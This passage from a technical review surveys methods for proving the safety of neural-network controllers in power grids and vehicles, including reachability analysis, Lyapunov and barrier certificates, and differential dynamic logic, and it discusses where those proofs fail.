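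These sets contain frequencies, voltages and angles, so an engineer can compare them directly with the operating limits. But the generators have conventional governors, and large grids are hard to analyze even without a neural network. In *Beyond Binary Controllability*, Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026) ran CORA on linearized grid models, which are easier to analyze than Althoff's. For a 9-bus grid with 12 dynamic variables and freely varying commands, CORA took 13 s and returned zonotopes with up to 34,057 directions. The same computation failed on grids with 39 and 200 buses, although other settings might have helped.

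Their own method finds only the distance between the set and a target, such as a recovered frequency after 10 s, without computing the set itself. It took less than 20 s for the 200-bus grid, with 694 variables. If the distance is positive, no command within the limits can reach the target, so no learned controller can either, at least in the linear model. A distance of zero does not establish whether a particular controller would reach the target.

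### Checking the network on its own

Verifying a neural network's outputs is a different problem from verifying the grid it controls. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) studied networks that classify a planned operating point as safe or unsafe, mostly by whether the grid would survive losing any single line on a given list. Such a network replaces a slow calculation, and in one test it was about 1,000 times faster.

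They turn the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. If a ReLU neuron has input z between −1 and 3 and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3r, y ≤ z + (1 − r), with r equal to 0 or 1

The output must be 0 when r = 0 and must equal z when r = 1, so the encoding is exact. A solver can then find the smallest change to the input that flips the classification. All smaller changes lie in a box around the original point, and the network's answer provably stays the same inside it.

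A network with 150 neurons, trained for a 9-bus grid, had an accuracy of 98.3% on test points, and a sparse version with 80% of its weights set to zero had 97.8%. In one query about the region around zero load and generation, the solver needed 473 s for the full network and 2.1 s for the sparse one. For a 162-bus grid and a network of 400 neurons, the solver found no answer for the full network in 50 minutes but took 22 s for the sparse one.

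A proof of this kind establishes how the network classifies inputs, but the classification may still be wrong. The region that the sparse 9-bus network provably classifies as safe is slightly larger than the truly safe region. The errors were more serious on the 162-bus grid with a full alternating-current model and uncertain loads, where a network labeled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points (4.4%) as safe. Overall accuracy can hide such errors. On a 14-bus grid, the network was 99.8% accurate, but labeling every point unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate.

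The solver's counterexamples are useful for training. Adding 1,152 misclassified points that it found near the training data raised the 9-bus network's test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

Correct outputs don't make a closed loop safe. Suppose a battery controller should absorb power when the frequency is high and supply it when the frequency is low. A verifier could prove that a network always does this. Now let the network absorb Kω at a frequency deviation of ω, in a grid with inertia M and no other forces, and let it hold each command for h seconds. Then

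ω_next = (1 − Kh/M)ω

If Kh/M is 3, the deviation changes sign and doubles at every step, because the command always has the right sign but is too strong for such infrequent updates. A network that gives the wrong sign for deviations below 0.001 Hz fails the check, but with fast updates the frequency settles only 0.001 Hz from nominal.

### Controllers that cannot add energy

One way to prove something about the closed loop is to restrict the network's shape so that every network of that shape works. The argument starts from the swing equation. Take one generator on a single line, with a battery that absorbs power u(ω):

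δ′ = ω
Mω′ = P − b sin δ − Dω − u(ω)

Suppose u(0) = 0, and let δ* be the stable angle at which P = b sin δ*. The energy function is

E = Mω²/2 + b(cos δ* − cos δ) − P(δ − δ*)

Its rate of change is ω · Mω′ + bω sin δ − Pω. Substituting the swing equation for Mω′ cancels the terms with P and b and leaves

E′ = −Dω² − ωu(ω)

If u always has the same sign as ω, the second term is never positive, so the controller can only remove energy, whatever the network's size, weights or training.

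With P = b/2, E is 0.685b at the unstable angle of 150 degrees. As in the two-machine system, a rotor that starts on the stable side with less energy than this settles at the stable angle, here 30 degrees, if D is positive. This threshold doesn't depend on u, so the proof certifies no larger a region for an excellent controller than for an idle battery.

*Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems* (Cui, 2024) extends the idea to many generators, each with a controller that uses only its local frequency. The proof sums the energies, and the power flows cancel because the power that leaves one end of a line arrives at the other.

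In a whole grid, after a lasting surplus or shortage of power, the frequency settles at a nonzero deviation ω*, where damping and the controllers together absorb the difference. The last term of E′ then becomes −(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)). For this term never to be positive, whatever the value of ω*, u must be monotone, meaning that it never decreases as ω increases.

In this case, a controller with the right sign can still let the grid settle at more than one frequency deviation. Suppose D = 1 and such a controller absorbs 3ω up to ω = 1, then linearly less until ω = 2, and 0.5 from there onward. With a surplus of 3.5, damping and the controller together balance the surplus at deviations of 0.875, 1.33 and 3, and the grid can settle at either the first or the last. With a monotone controller, they balance it at only one deviation.

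Under Cui's theorem, monotone controllers make the equilibrium locally stable for any line strengths and any grid layout. The theorem also gives a region from which the grid is supposed to recover, but that region is too large. It consists of all states in which the angles at the two ends of every line differ by less than 90 degrees, at any speed. With light damping and a weak monotone controller, a rotor at 30 degrees that spins fast enough to have an energy of b passes 150 degrees and falls out of step. The energy limit from the one-generator example is safer to use.

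A network built from ReLU functions can be monotone by design. Its output is a straight line between the points where neurons switch on, so it is monotone if no slope is negative. For example, 2 ReLU(ω) − 1.5 ReLU(ω − 0.1) has a slope of 2 between 0 and 0.1 and a slope of 0.5 above 0.1. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the slopes and switching points freely, since the theorem covers every setting it can reach.

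Cui tested this on a system with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. The monotone networks had about 11% lower cost, a combination of the largest frequency deviation and the control effort, than the best linear controllers. An unrestricted network also appeared to train successfully, with its training cost leveling off, but it made the grid unstable, a failure the theorem rules out for monotone networks.

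The theorem assumes that lines lose no power. With losses, the flows no longer cancel, and Cui's version of the theorem for lossy lines requires a minimum amount of damping. In a simulation with less damping, the grid drifted away from its operating point.

Cui models voltage control in discrete time steps, and the controller's slopes need an upper limit too. With a single bus, the voltage deviation follows v_next = v − Xu(v), where X measures how strongly the inverter's output affects the voltage. If u = kv, the deviation shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2/X. The battery example broke the same kind of limit because Kh/M was 3 and needed to be below 2.

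Cui chose a separate slope limit for each bus, which lowered the average cost by about 5% compared with the simplest safe choice for many buses, a single limit for all of them. The resulting networks had a cost about 18% lower than that of the best linear controllers. The continuous-time frequency theorem sets no upper limit on slope, so a digital controller that relies on it has to update fast enough for the controller's steepest slope.

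### Bounding the activation functions

A second approach accepts a more general network and bounds its activation functions. For example, the function tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1, lies between 0.76z and z when z is between 0 and 1, and symmetrically for negative z. Engineers call such a pair of lines a sector. The proof treats the output w of the activation function as an unknown number that satisfies

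(w − 0.76z)(z − w) ≥ 0

Take a system with one state variable that grows by 20% per step without control, and a network that consists of a single neuron:

x_next = 1.2x − 0.8w, with w = tanh(x)

With V = x², the change in V over one step is 0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w². Adding the sector expression, with z = x, gives

−0.32x² − 0.16xw − 0.36w²

This is negative for all x and w that aren't both zero. Since the sector expression is never negative for |x| ≤ 1, the change in V must be negative by itself. So x shrinks at every step and stays within that range. For large x the neuron levels off and can't counter the growth, so the proof is only local.

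With many state variables and neurons, the same expression becomes a matrix, and the condition that it be negative becomes a matrix inequality. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built this condition into training. In the paper's microgrid, a small local grid, wind turbines help diesel generators by briefly releasing energy from the turbines' spinning rotors.

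The proof uses a model with four state variables: the diesel generator's speed, its mechanical power, its valve position and the wind turbine's rotor speed. For each of many sampled load changes, an optimization program first computes the smallest turbine support that keeps the frequency above its limit. The network then learns to reproduce these answers using only measurements of the four variables as input, not the size of the load change.

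Searching for the weights and the function V together isn't a convex problem, so the training alternates between three steps. One adjusts the weights to imitate the examples, another finds matrices that satisfy the stability condition, and a third reduces the mismatch between the weights and the matrices. Training stops when the mismatch falls below a tolerance. Some mismatch can remain, so a strict proof needs a final check with the finished weights. This check is easy because the inequality is convex once the weights are fixed.

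The proof shows that the linear four-variable model returns to its equilibrium when no disturbance acts. It doesn't account for limits on the turbine's power or for a deadband that Kamal and colleagues added later, which sets small commands to zero so that the turbine doesn't react to the network's errors when nothing is wrong.

The proof does not cover the frequency limit of 59.5 Hz. In simulations of the four-variable model, the frequency sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the neural network imitates the examples imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. A load increase of 0.75 MW pulled the frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network and about 59.5 Hz with it.

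Those results are encouraging but leave little room for error. The training examples use as little turbine power as possible, so a well-trained network stops the fall just at the limit. Training against a stricter limit, as Kamal and colleagues suggest, would provide a margin but use more turbine power.

In one of their preliminary experiments, a linear controller trained without a stability condition kept the first dip within the limit, but the oscillations grew afterwards.

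### Turning a finite mesh into a proof

A third approach is to learn a Lyapunov function for the grid. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Power System Transient Stability* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexample-guided training, with dReal as the verifier, to find a controller and a Lyapunov function together. dReal needs the grid's equations to compute how the Lyapunov function changes, although the paper describes the framework as model-free.

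In *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) replaced the slow solver with a mesh of points. They studied railway power supplies in which several substations feed the same overhead line through electronic converters. The converters use droop control, a conventional rule that shifts each converter's voltage angle according to the power it delivers. Only the Lyapunov function is a neural network, so the paper does not prove anything about a learned controller, although its method could be used for one.

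The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change from point to point. Suppose the rate V′ can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within a distance h of some mesh point. If V′ is below −Lh at every mesh point, it must be negative everywhere, because it can rise by at most Lh between any state and its nearest mesh point. With L = 2 and h = 0.05, V′ has to be below −0.1 at each mesh point.

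The number of mesh points grows quickly with dimension. In a box 2 units wide in each variable, keeping every state within 0.05 of a mesh point takes about 43,000 points for three variables, 185 million for five and 10¹⁸ for ten.

The table gives each method's computing time and the estimated share of the studied region that the method certified. The SMT column covers an earlier neural method that uses a solver.

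| Substations | Mesh | SMT solver | Sum of squares | Matrix inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 s, 51% | 72 s, 41% | 4 s, 22% | 130 s, 22% |
| 4 | 295 s, 53% | 3,664 s, 46% | 52 s, 30% | 6,651 s, 24% |
| 5 | 2,361 s, 63% | failed after 13.5 h | 1,201 s, 48% | 10,928 s, 2% |

The mesh method certified the largest region in every case. Sum-of-squares programming was faster, but it certified a polynomial approximation of the system. Adding a fourth substation increased the mesh method's running time 13-fold, and adding a fifth increased it 8-fold. If each further substation multiplied the time by 8, ten substations would take about two and a half years.

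The mesh result is a proof only if the Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound, but Liu and colleagues estimate theirs. They measure how fast the system's equations vary at the equilibrium alone, and how steep V is at the mesh points alone. The first estimate can easily be too low. In the Waterloo study's two-machine system, the sine term has a slope of 0.5 at the equilibrium but 1 elsewhere, so measuring only at the equilibrium would underestimate that term by half. The formula for L also leaves out the curvature of V, which affects how fast V′ changes.

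If L is correct, the test must also fail at any mesh point within h of the equilibrium, because V′ is zero at the equilibrium. The Waterloo study covered this neighborhood with a separate proof, but the theorem in this paper does not exclude it.

Both problems can be solved, because a sine's slope never exceeds 1 and the network's weights give a guaranteed bound on the slope and curvature of V. These bounds would be larger than the estimates, so the mesh would have to be finer, which would shrink the advantage over the solver by an unknown amount.

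Liu and colleagues connected real control boards to a simulated railway, and the system recovered from all six faults they report. This supports the certified regions, although six trajectories can't test a whole region.

### Conditions checked only on samples

Many learned certificates for grids come with no argument about the states between samples. In *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train networks to satisfy a generalized Lyapunov condition, in which a controller may not supply more energy than the system dissipates. The training penalizes the worst violation in each batch of recorded states and adds a margin. Their theorem requires the condition to hold at every state, but the training enforces it only at the recorded ones. In simulations, the controllers worked on a standard test grid with four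 converters.

Their method needs no equations for the grid, which helps when a manufacturer keeps a converter's software secret. But without equations, or at least a trustworthy Lipschitz constant, nobody can extend the check to the states between those tested. Statistical methods can instead estimate, with a stated confidence, a region in which an inverter is stable.

Barrier functions in reinforcement learning have the same weakness if training enforces their conditions only through penalties on sampled states. Kamal and colleagues mention two studies that add control barrier functions to reinforcement learning for frequency control. Random samples rarely land on the boundary of the safe set, where the barrier condition matters most. If the condition is violated in 0.01% of the region, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random samples will all miss the violation. A trajectory that passes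 through the missed area can still leave the safe set.

### Why a stability proof does not limit the dip

The monotone theorem also covers a controller that always commands zero, so it can't guarantee a smaller frequency dip than the grid would have without the controller.

A stronger controller limits how far the frequency falls after a loss of generation. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 2% of its generation and has damping of 1, so that a 1% drop in frequency reduces demand by 1%. If a battery supplies K times the frequency drop, and the lines and turbine governors are ignored, the deviation approaches 2%/(1 + K). With K = 0, the frequency falls by 1.2 Hz. The grid is provably stable for every K from zero upward, but the frequency stays within 0.5 Hz of normal only if K is at least 1.4.

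The claim has to specify the size of the disturbance and the controller's response time. In the microgrid that Kamal and colleagues simulate, the two diesel generators store so little energy that a sudden 0.75 MW load makes the frequency fall at about 5.6 Hz per second. Without any response it would reach 59.5 Hz in 0.09 s. A delay of a few hundredths of a second in measuring the frequency can determine whether the dip stays within its limit, though it hardly affects a proof that the grid eventually settles.

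Some relays trip on the rate of change of frequency instead of the frequency. The initial rate depends only on the lost power and the inertia, so no controller can reduce it once the power is lost.

### What relays, limits and voltages do to the proofs

Relays can undermine a proof because they change the grid. Kamal and colleagues argue that the small violations in their simulations would usually not trigger load shedding, since a relay waits before acting. That is probably true of brief dips, but the claim being proved should account for the delay by limiting how long the frequency can stay below the threshold as well as how far it can fall.

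If a relay disconnects a line, the balance point and the certified region both change. In the one-generator example, losing a quarter of the line's strength moves the stable angle from 30 to 42 degrees and lowers the energy limit from 0.685b to 0.277b. A rotor at rest at the old angle is still well inside the new limit, but one already swinging from an earlier fault may not be.

The monotone condition doesn't depend on the grid's layout, so only the energy limit needs recalculating when the layout changes. A learned Lyapunov function, however, usually becomes invalid. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, point out that such functions may remain valid when the grid's parameters change, but not when its layout does. They propose building the function from small networks, one for each type of component, so that it can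 be reassembled for a new layout. They allow the assembled function to be checked by sampling, which again leaves the states between samples unchecked.

Cui's stability argument still holds when a device saturates, meaning it reaches its maximum power, because a monotone command that stops rising at some limit is still monotone. However, the frequency the grid settles at can be much worse, because once every battery is at its limit, only damping and the generators can absorb the rest of the imbalance. Kamal and colleagues' proof would need an extra sector for the limit, which might make the matrix inequality impossible to satisfy.

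Stored energy also limits how long a device can supply extra power. A wind turbine in the microgrid holds about 4 MJ in its rotor at rated speed. Supplying an extra 0.3 MW for 5 s would use 1.5 MJ and slow the rotor by about a fifth, after which the rotor has to regain speed. The four-variable model includes the rotor's speed, but the swing equation with u(ω) has no variable for stored energy, so its proof assumes that a battery never runs empty.

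Inverters have a limit on current rather than power. When the voltage falls to half its nominal value, an inverter at its current limit can deliver only half its usual maximum power, regardless of the frequency controller's command. The proof with monotone controllers requires the inverter's power to depend on frequency alone, but at the current limit it also depends on voltage, though it still has the right sign. The problem is more basic in the railway model, which represents each converter as a voltage source of fixed strength. A converter that reaches its current limit during a short circuit no longer behaves like one.

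None of the three models can represent such a voltage drop. Cui's frequency model fixes every voltage at its nominal value, the railway model keeps only the angles, and the four-variable microgrid model has no voltages at all. For this reason, the safety filter in *Power System CBFs* works on the full DAE. Althoff's method already bounds the voltages, but applying it to a learned controller would also require bounding the neural network's output at every control step. The calculation took about an hour for 30 buses even with conventional governors.

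## Proofs about learned controllers in vehicles

Modeling a car takes far fewer equations than modeling a grid, so several proofs about vehicles cover the whole closed loop, including the neural network. The tasks are narrow: following the car ahead, keeping to a lane or path, reaching a target position, and driving around a known track. In most of these proofs, the network receives exact positions and speeds instead of sensor readings, and there is at most one other car on the road.

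### What the models of a car leave out

The simplest model treats the car as a point with a position, a speed and perhaps a lag in its acceleration. This is enough for following another car on a straight road, but the point can't steer. For steering, most proofs use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another:

x′ = v cos θ
y′ = v sin θ
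θ′ = (v/L) tan δ

Here θ is the heading, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. The model assumes that each wheel rolls exactly in the direction it points, which is reasonable at low speed. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at about 5 m/s.

A dynamic bicycle model adds the car's sideways speed and rate of turning, and computes the sideways force on the tyres. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a 1,500 kg car. With that paper's constants, the standard form of the model turns about 1% faster than the kinematic model in a steady turn at 8 m/s, and about 25% faster at 30 m/s. A proof that uses the kinematic model at motorway speed therefore describes a car that steers noticeably differently from the dynamic model's.

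The dynamic model makes the tyre force proportional to the tyre's slip angle, with no maximum. In the model, steering by 5 degrees at 30 m/s would give a sideways acceleration of about 38 m/s², whereas ordinary tyres start to slide at roughly 10 m/s². The model also divides by the speed, so it is not valid near a standstill.

Path tracking has a Lyapunov proof on a model with two state variables, and the barrier certificate for a car following a straight line is a simple case of lane keeping. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) also studies lane keeping, but its network imitates the car instead of controlling it. The network has hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, and the method looks for the states from which some steering command can always keep the car in its lane. The car is 2 m wide and the lane 3.5 m, so a centered car has 0.75 m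 to spare on each side. The network's mean squared error is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the error at some states could be larger, so the result applies only to the network and not to the car it imitates, as with the quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP.

### A guarantee with no time limit

The competition tools proved that the cruise control keeps its distance for 5 s. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety with no time limit, in two steps. They first prove which commands are safe in which states, without considering any neural network. A network verifier then checks that the network gives only commands that are safe in the current state.

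The first half uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that contain differential equations. For cruise control, the program is a loop that chooses any command that passes a test, lets the cars move for at most T seconds, and repeats any number of times. Such a description of all permitted commands is called a control envelope, and a single proof about it covers every controller that stays within it.

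Let p be the gap to the car ahead and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when the follower is catching up. The car ahead drives at constant speed, and the follower's command sets a, the rate of change of v:

p′ = v
v′ = a

Full braking gives a = B. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is

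p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

The second part requires enough room to match the other car's speed by braking fully, like the value function for the car heading toward an obstacle. A command a passes the test if there is still enough room after T seconds:

p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

A further condition ensures that the gap doesn't close within the T seconds. The envelope always permits full braking, so a safe command is always available. By induction, the gap never closes. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

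Suppose B is 8 m/s², T is 0.1 s and the gap is shrinking at 20 m/s, so that full braking needs 25 m. At a gap of 28 m, the follower may hold its speed, because 26 m will be left after 0.1 s. At 26 m, holding its speed would leave only 24 m, so it must brake at about 4 m/s² or more.

For the second half, the ModelPlex method turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command. The verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's command violates the formula. If no such state exists, the network is one of the controllers already proved safe. This check doesn't involve differential equations and, as with a certificate, errors can't build up over time.

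The formula contains squares and several alternative conditions, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, therefore encloses each nonlinear term between piecewise linear bounds and splits the problem into linear cases. A violation found this way may be an artifact of the bounds, so the tool fixes the network's on/off pattern in the region, which makes the network linear, and a solver decides whether the region contains a real violation. This check makes the method complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

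Teuber and colleagues trained cruise controllers with two and four layers of 64 neurons. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 s. The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting some runs in the regions where it had failed. The verification tool then proved it safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a separate emergency brake would have to take over. The example uses a braking deceleration of B = 100, which in m/s² would be about ten times what road tyres can deliver, so it demonstrates the method rather than a usable cruise control.

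They also ran four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s. N³V took 124 s for the whole range of states. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since N³V starts from a known braking formula and the reachability tools had only the equations, but it shows how much time such a formula can save when engineers have one.

The method's largest test covered eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU neurons and is used after a different previous advisory. With the other aircraft in level flight, the tool proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It found violations in the other six, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, which caused a near-collision 6 s later. The two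 networks proved safe for level flight also had violations when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

A steering network for an airship shows why testing had missed such faults. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, yet the tool found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the state space. The test winds were random and almost never produced the dangerous sequences of gusts.

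### From laser scans to steering

A cruise controller that receives the exact gap to the car ahead doesn't have to deal with sensing. Ivanov and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with a small racing car whose network steers using only lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. The track's corridors form a square. The throttle is constant, the top speed is about 2.4 m/s, and the network chooses a steering angle ten times a second.

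In the sensor model, if a wall is at distance d and a ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular to the wall, the ray's length is d/cos φ. For a wall 0.7 m away, turning the car by one degree can change the length of a ray at 10 degrees by about 2 mm and that of a ray at 80 degrees by 44 cm. A small uncertainty in heading can become a large uncertainty in the network's input. Near a corner, the tool may also be unable to determine which wall a ray hits, and it then has to analyze every possibility.

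The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every step without a crash and a penalty for sharp steering on the straights, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify. The claim to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, which is long enough to take one turn.

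Verisig, which converts the network into a hybrid system, proved this for 10 of 12 controllers that used 21 rays. It had to cut the strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 cm wide, and each piece took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, depending on the controller. For the slowest controller, the 40 pieces take more than ten days of computation in total, although a machine with many processors can run them in parallel. About a tenth of the time was spent analyzing the network, and the rest on the car and its sensor.

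With 41 rays, Verisig verified 98 of the 100 pieces for one controller, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped the runs on the other two after 24 hours. Verisig failed on a larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61 rays.

The researchers then drove the physical car with all 12 controllers, ten times each in two versions of the corridor. The table shows the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

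| Controllers | Most reflective surfaces covered | Ordinary corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One verified controller crashed into a wall in all ten runs in the ordinary corridor. The proof held for its model, but the model left out reflections. When a shiny surface deflects a laser beam, the scanner reports open space. Removing five random rays near the turn in simulation reproduced the crashes, and the same controller stayed safe in only 24% of runs. Attempts to train a controller to handle such faults failed.

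The two unverified controllers did about as well as the verified ones when most reflective surfaces were covered. Two controllers are too few to show much about the value of verification, but these two clearly didn't drive badly even though their proofs had failed. The training algorithm mattered more in the ordinary corridor, where controllers from one algorithm completed 50 of 60 runs safely and those from the other completed 22 of 60.

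Later work has addressed the length of the computation. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues divide the track into segments, such as straights and turns, and treat each as a separate learning and verification task. These short proofs can be chained if every car leaving one segment is in the set of starting states covered by the next proof. Newer tools such as POLAR-Express also keep tighter bounds over many control steps. The proof for the lidar-guided quadrotor has no time limit, but it covers only six lidar rays and flat ground.

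### What other drivers may do

The racing car was alone on its track, and the car ahead of the cruise controller never changed speed. A proof for real traffic has to include other drivers' actions in the disturbance set, with explicit limits. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for two cars in one lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within fixed limits at any moment, safe or not. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds and can always brake at a rate of at least b, while the other car can brake at up to B.

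If the controlled car is behind, it must be able to stop behind the point where the other car would stop under its hardest braking:

x + v²/(2b) + ℓ < x₀ + v₀²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₀ and v₀ are those of the other car, and ℓ is the length of a car. The full condition adds the distance covered before the next command.

The bound on B strongly affects the required gap. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s. If the other car can't brake harder than 5 m/s², a gap of 3 m is enough for the controlled car to hold its speed. If the other car can brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be about 37 m. If it could stop instantly, for instance by hitting something, the gap would have to be 93 m. In dense traffic, other cars will soon move into a gap that large.

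Prebet and colleagues also prove safety when the controlled car is in front. The worst case is then a car behind that accelerates to the speed limit, which the controlled car avoids by speeding up. But if there are cars both ahead and behind, and the one ahead stops while the one behind keeps going, the controlled car can't avoid both, whatever the initial distances. A useful proof for a line of traffic therefore has to assume that the driver behind will brake too, so it doesn't cover a driver who fails to.

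Cars in neighboring lanes raise the same difficulty. A car that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² can move 4 m in 2 s, more than the width of a lane. If a proof assumes that every neighboring car might do this at any time, the controlled car's own lane soon counts as unsafe. Fan and colleagues note that such cautious assumptions can leave no feasible route. Assuming that other drivers stay in their lanes makes driving possible again, but the guarantee then holds only if they do. Updating the traffic prediction during the drive shortens the time over which such assumptions must hold.

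KeYmaera X proved the two-car conditions, but neither of the networks that Prebet and colleagues then trained satisfied them. The first network could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions containing violations. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes. The simulator's drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

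The second network was trained in a simulator where cars began an emergency stop with 15% probability at each control step. It then drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with violations. The test runs had missed starting points in these regions that led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

The simulator's time steps were too large, which caused a few crashes that seemed to contradict the proof because the car had braked immediately. These crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues made the steps smaller. They also found that the "brake" command of the networks supplied with the simulator lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. A proof that assumes "brake" slows the car doesn't apply to such a car, so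 they trained new networks.

### Fast estimates of reachable sets

Checking a maneuver in traffic requires computing new reachable sets whenever the situation changes. Exact or carefully bounded methods are often too slow, so several recent studies train a network to produce the sets directly. Many use a neural operator, a network that learns to turn a whole problem, such as a map of obstacles, into its solution. *HJRNO* (2025) applies this to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and produces the backward reachable tube for a new obstacle shape in about a millisecond.

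Fan and colleagues use the dynamic bicycle model, for which NNV takes about 10 s to compute one step of a single car's reachable set. They trained a network on a million of NNV's results, and it predicts the range of every state variable in about 0.1 s. In 200 random test scenarios with one or two cars, the network's results always matched NNV's on whether the maneuver was safe. Predicting five steps still takes about half a second, while the car in their traffic demonstration receives a new command every 0.2 s.

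Agreement on 200 scenarios is not a proof. In the single-car tests, the predicted ranges after five steps covered only 95% of the area NNV computed for the car's position. NNV over-approximates, so some of the missing area may be unreachable, but the network's output doesn't show which part. Suppose the car's front bumper can reach 20 m and the network predicts 19.8 m. A scenario with a car parked at 19.9 m then passes the check, although a collision is possible. The next step also starts from a set that is too small, and in these tests coverage fell with every step.

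A proved error bound would fix this. If a verifier had shown that the predicted limit is never off by more than 0.2 m for any input, one could widen every range by 0.2 m at each step and get a sound result. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) has no proved bound, so it calls the safe set from a learned value function only a "candidate safe set" and corrects it with a statistical method.

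*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* shows what a real bound looks like for a learned value function. Let ε₁ be the largest error at the final time T, and ε₂ the largest amount by which the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at any state and time. Then at time t

|V_learned − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 and a horizon of 1 s, the learned value is within 0.03 of the true value at the start. Treating every state with a learned value of 0.03 or less as unsafe therefore catches every unsafe state. During counterexample-guided training, the solver dReal checks both bounds over the whole region. The published example is a point mass with only a position and a speed.

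For more complicated models, researchers usually give only probabilistic guarantees. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, predict the states from which a wheeled robot can retreat to a safe area around newly discovered obstacles. They draw random states from the predicted set, simulate the retreat from each and count the failures. If 1,375 independent samples all succeed, they can be 99.9999% confident that the retreat fails from at most 1% of the set. To cover every allowed disturbance, each simulated path must keep an extra distance from obstacles, which grows to about half a meter after 8 s. However, the guarantee is for a state chosen at random, so it doesn't protect a robot that keeps returning to states from which the retreat fails.

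Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, compute tighter reachable sets from recorded data, without a neural network. They describe the vehicle with additional variables chosen so that its motion becomes nearly linear, and represent the reachable sets as zonotopes. They prove that the computed sets contain the true reachable set if the system meets the method's assumptions. On a real autonomous vehicle, the sets were much tighter than those of earlier methods.

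### Why full driving networks lack a proof

No published closed-loop proof appears to cover an end-to-end driving network, which turns images and other sensor data into steering and braking in ordinary traffic. The racing controllers are the closest in structure, since they compute steering directly from sensor readings. But they use only 21 of the sensor's 1,081 rays, drive in a corridor of known shape, and have at most 256 hidden neurons each.

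Cameras are the most basic obstacle. There is no usable equation for their images, which also prevents verification with a control envelope. The envelope limits the command for a given gap and speed, so a verifier can check a network that takes those two numbers as input. If the network takes an image instead, the verifier needs the set of gaps that could have produced that image.

The size of image-processing networks is a separate problem. Existing proofs about large image classifiers cover small changes to one image, whereas a driving proof has to cover every image the car might encounter. Ivanov and colleagues avoided convolutional networks, the usual type for images, because their verifier would have had to expand each layer into a much larger fully connected layer.

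The proof is still hard when a conventional planner replaces part of the network. Many planners choose commands by repeatedly improving a trial plan, and the proof has to cover those calculations too. Le and colleagues treat each improvement as an extra step of the closed loop. For a cart-pole, the formula for improving only the first command has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. Their work covers a planar quadrotor and a cart-pole for 5 s, and they describe it as a first step.

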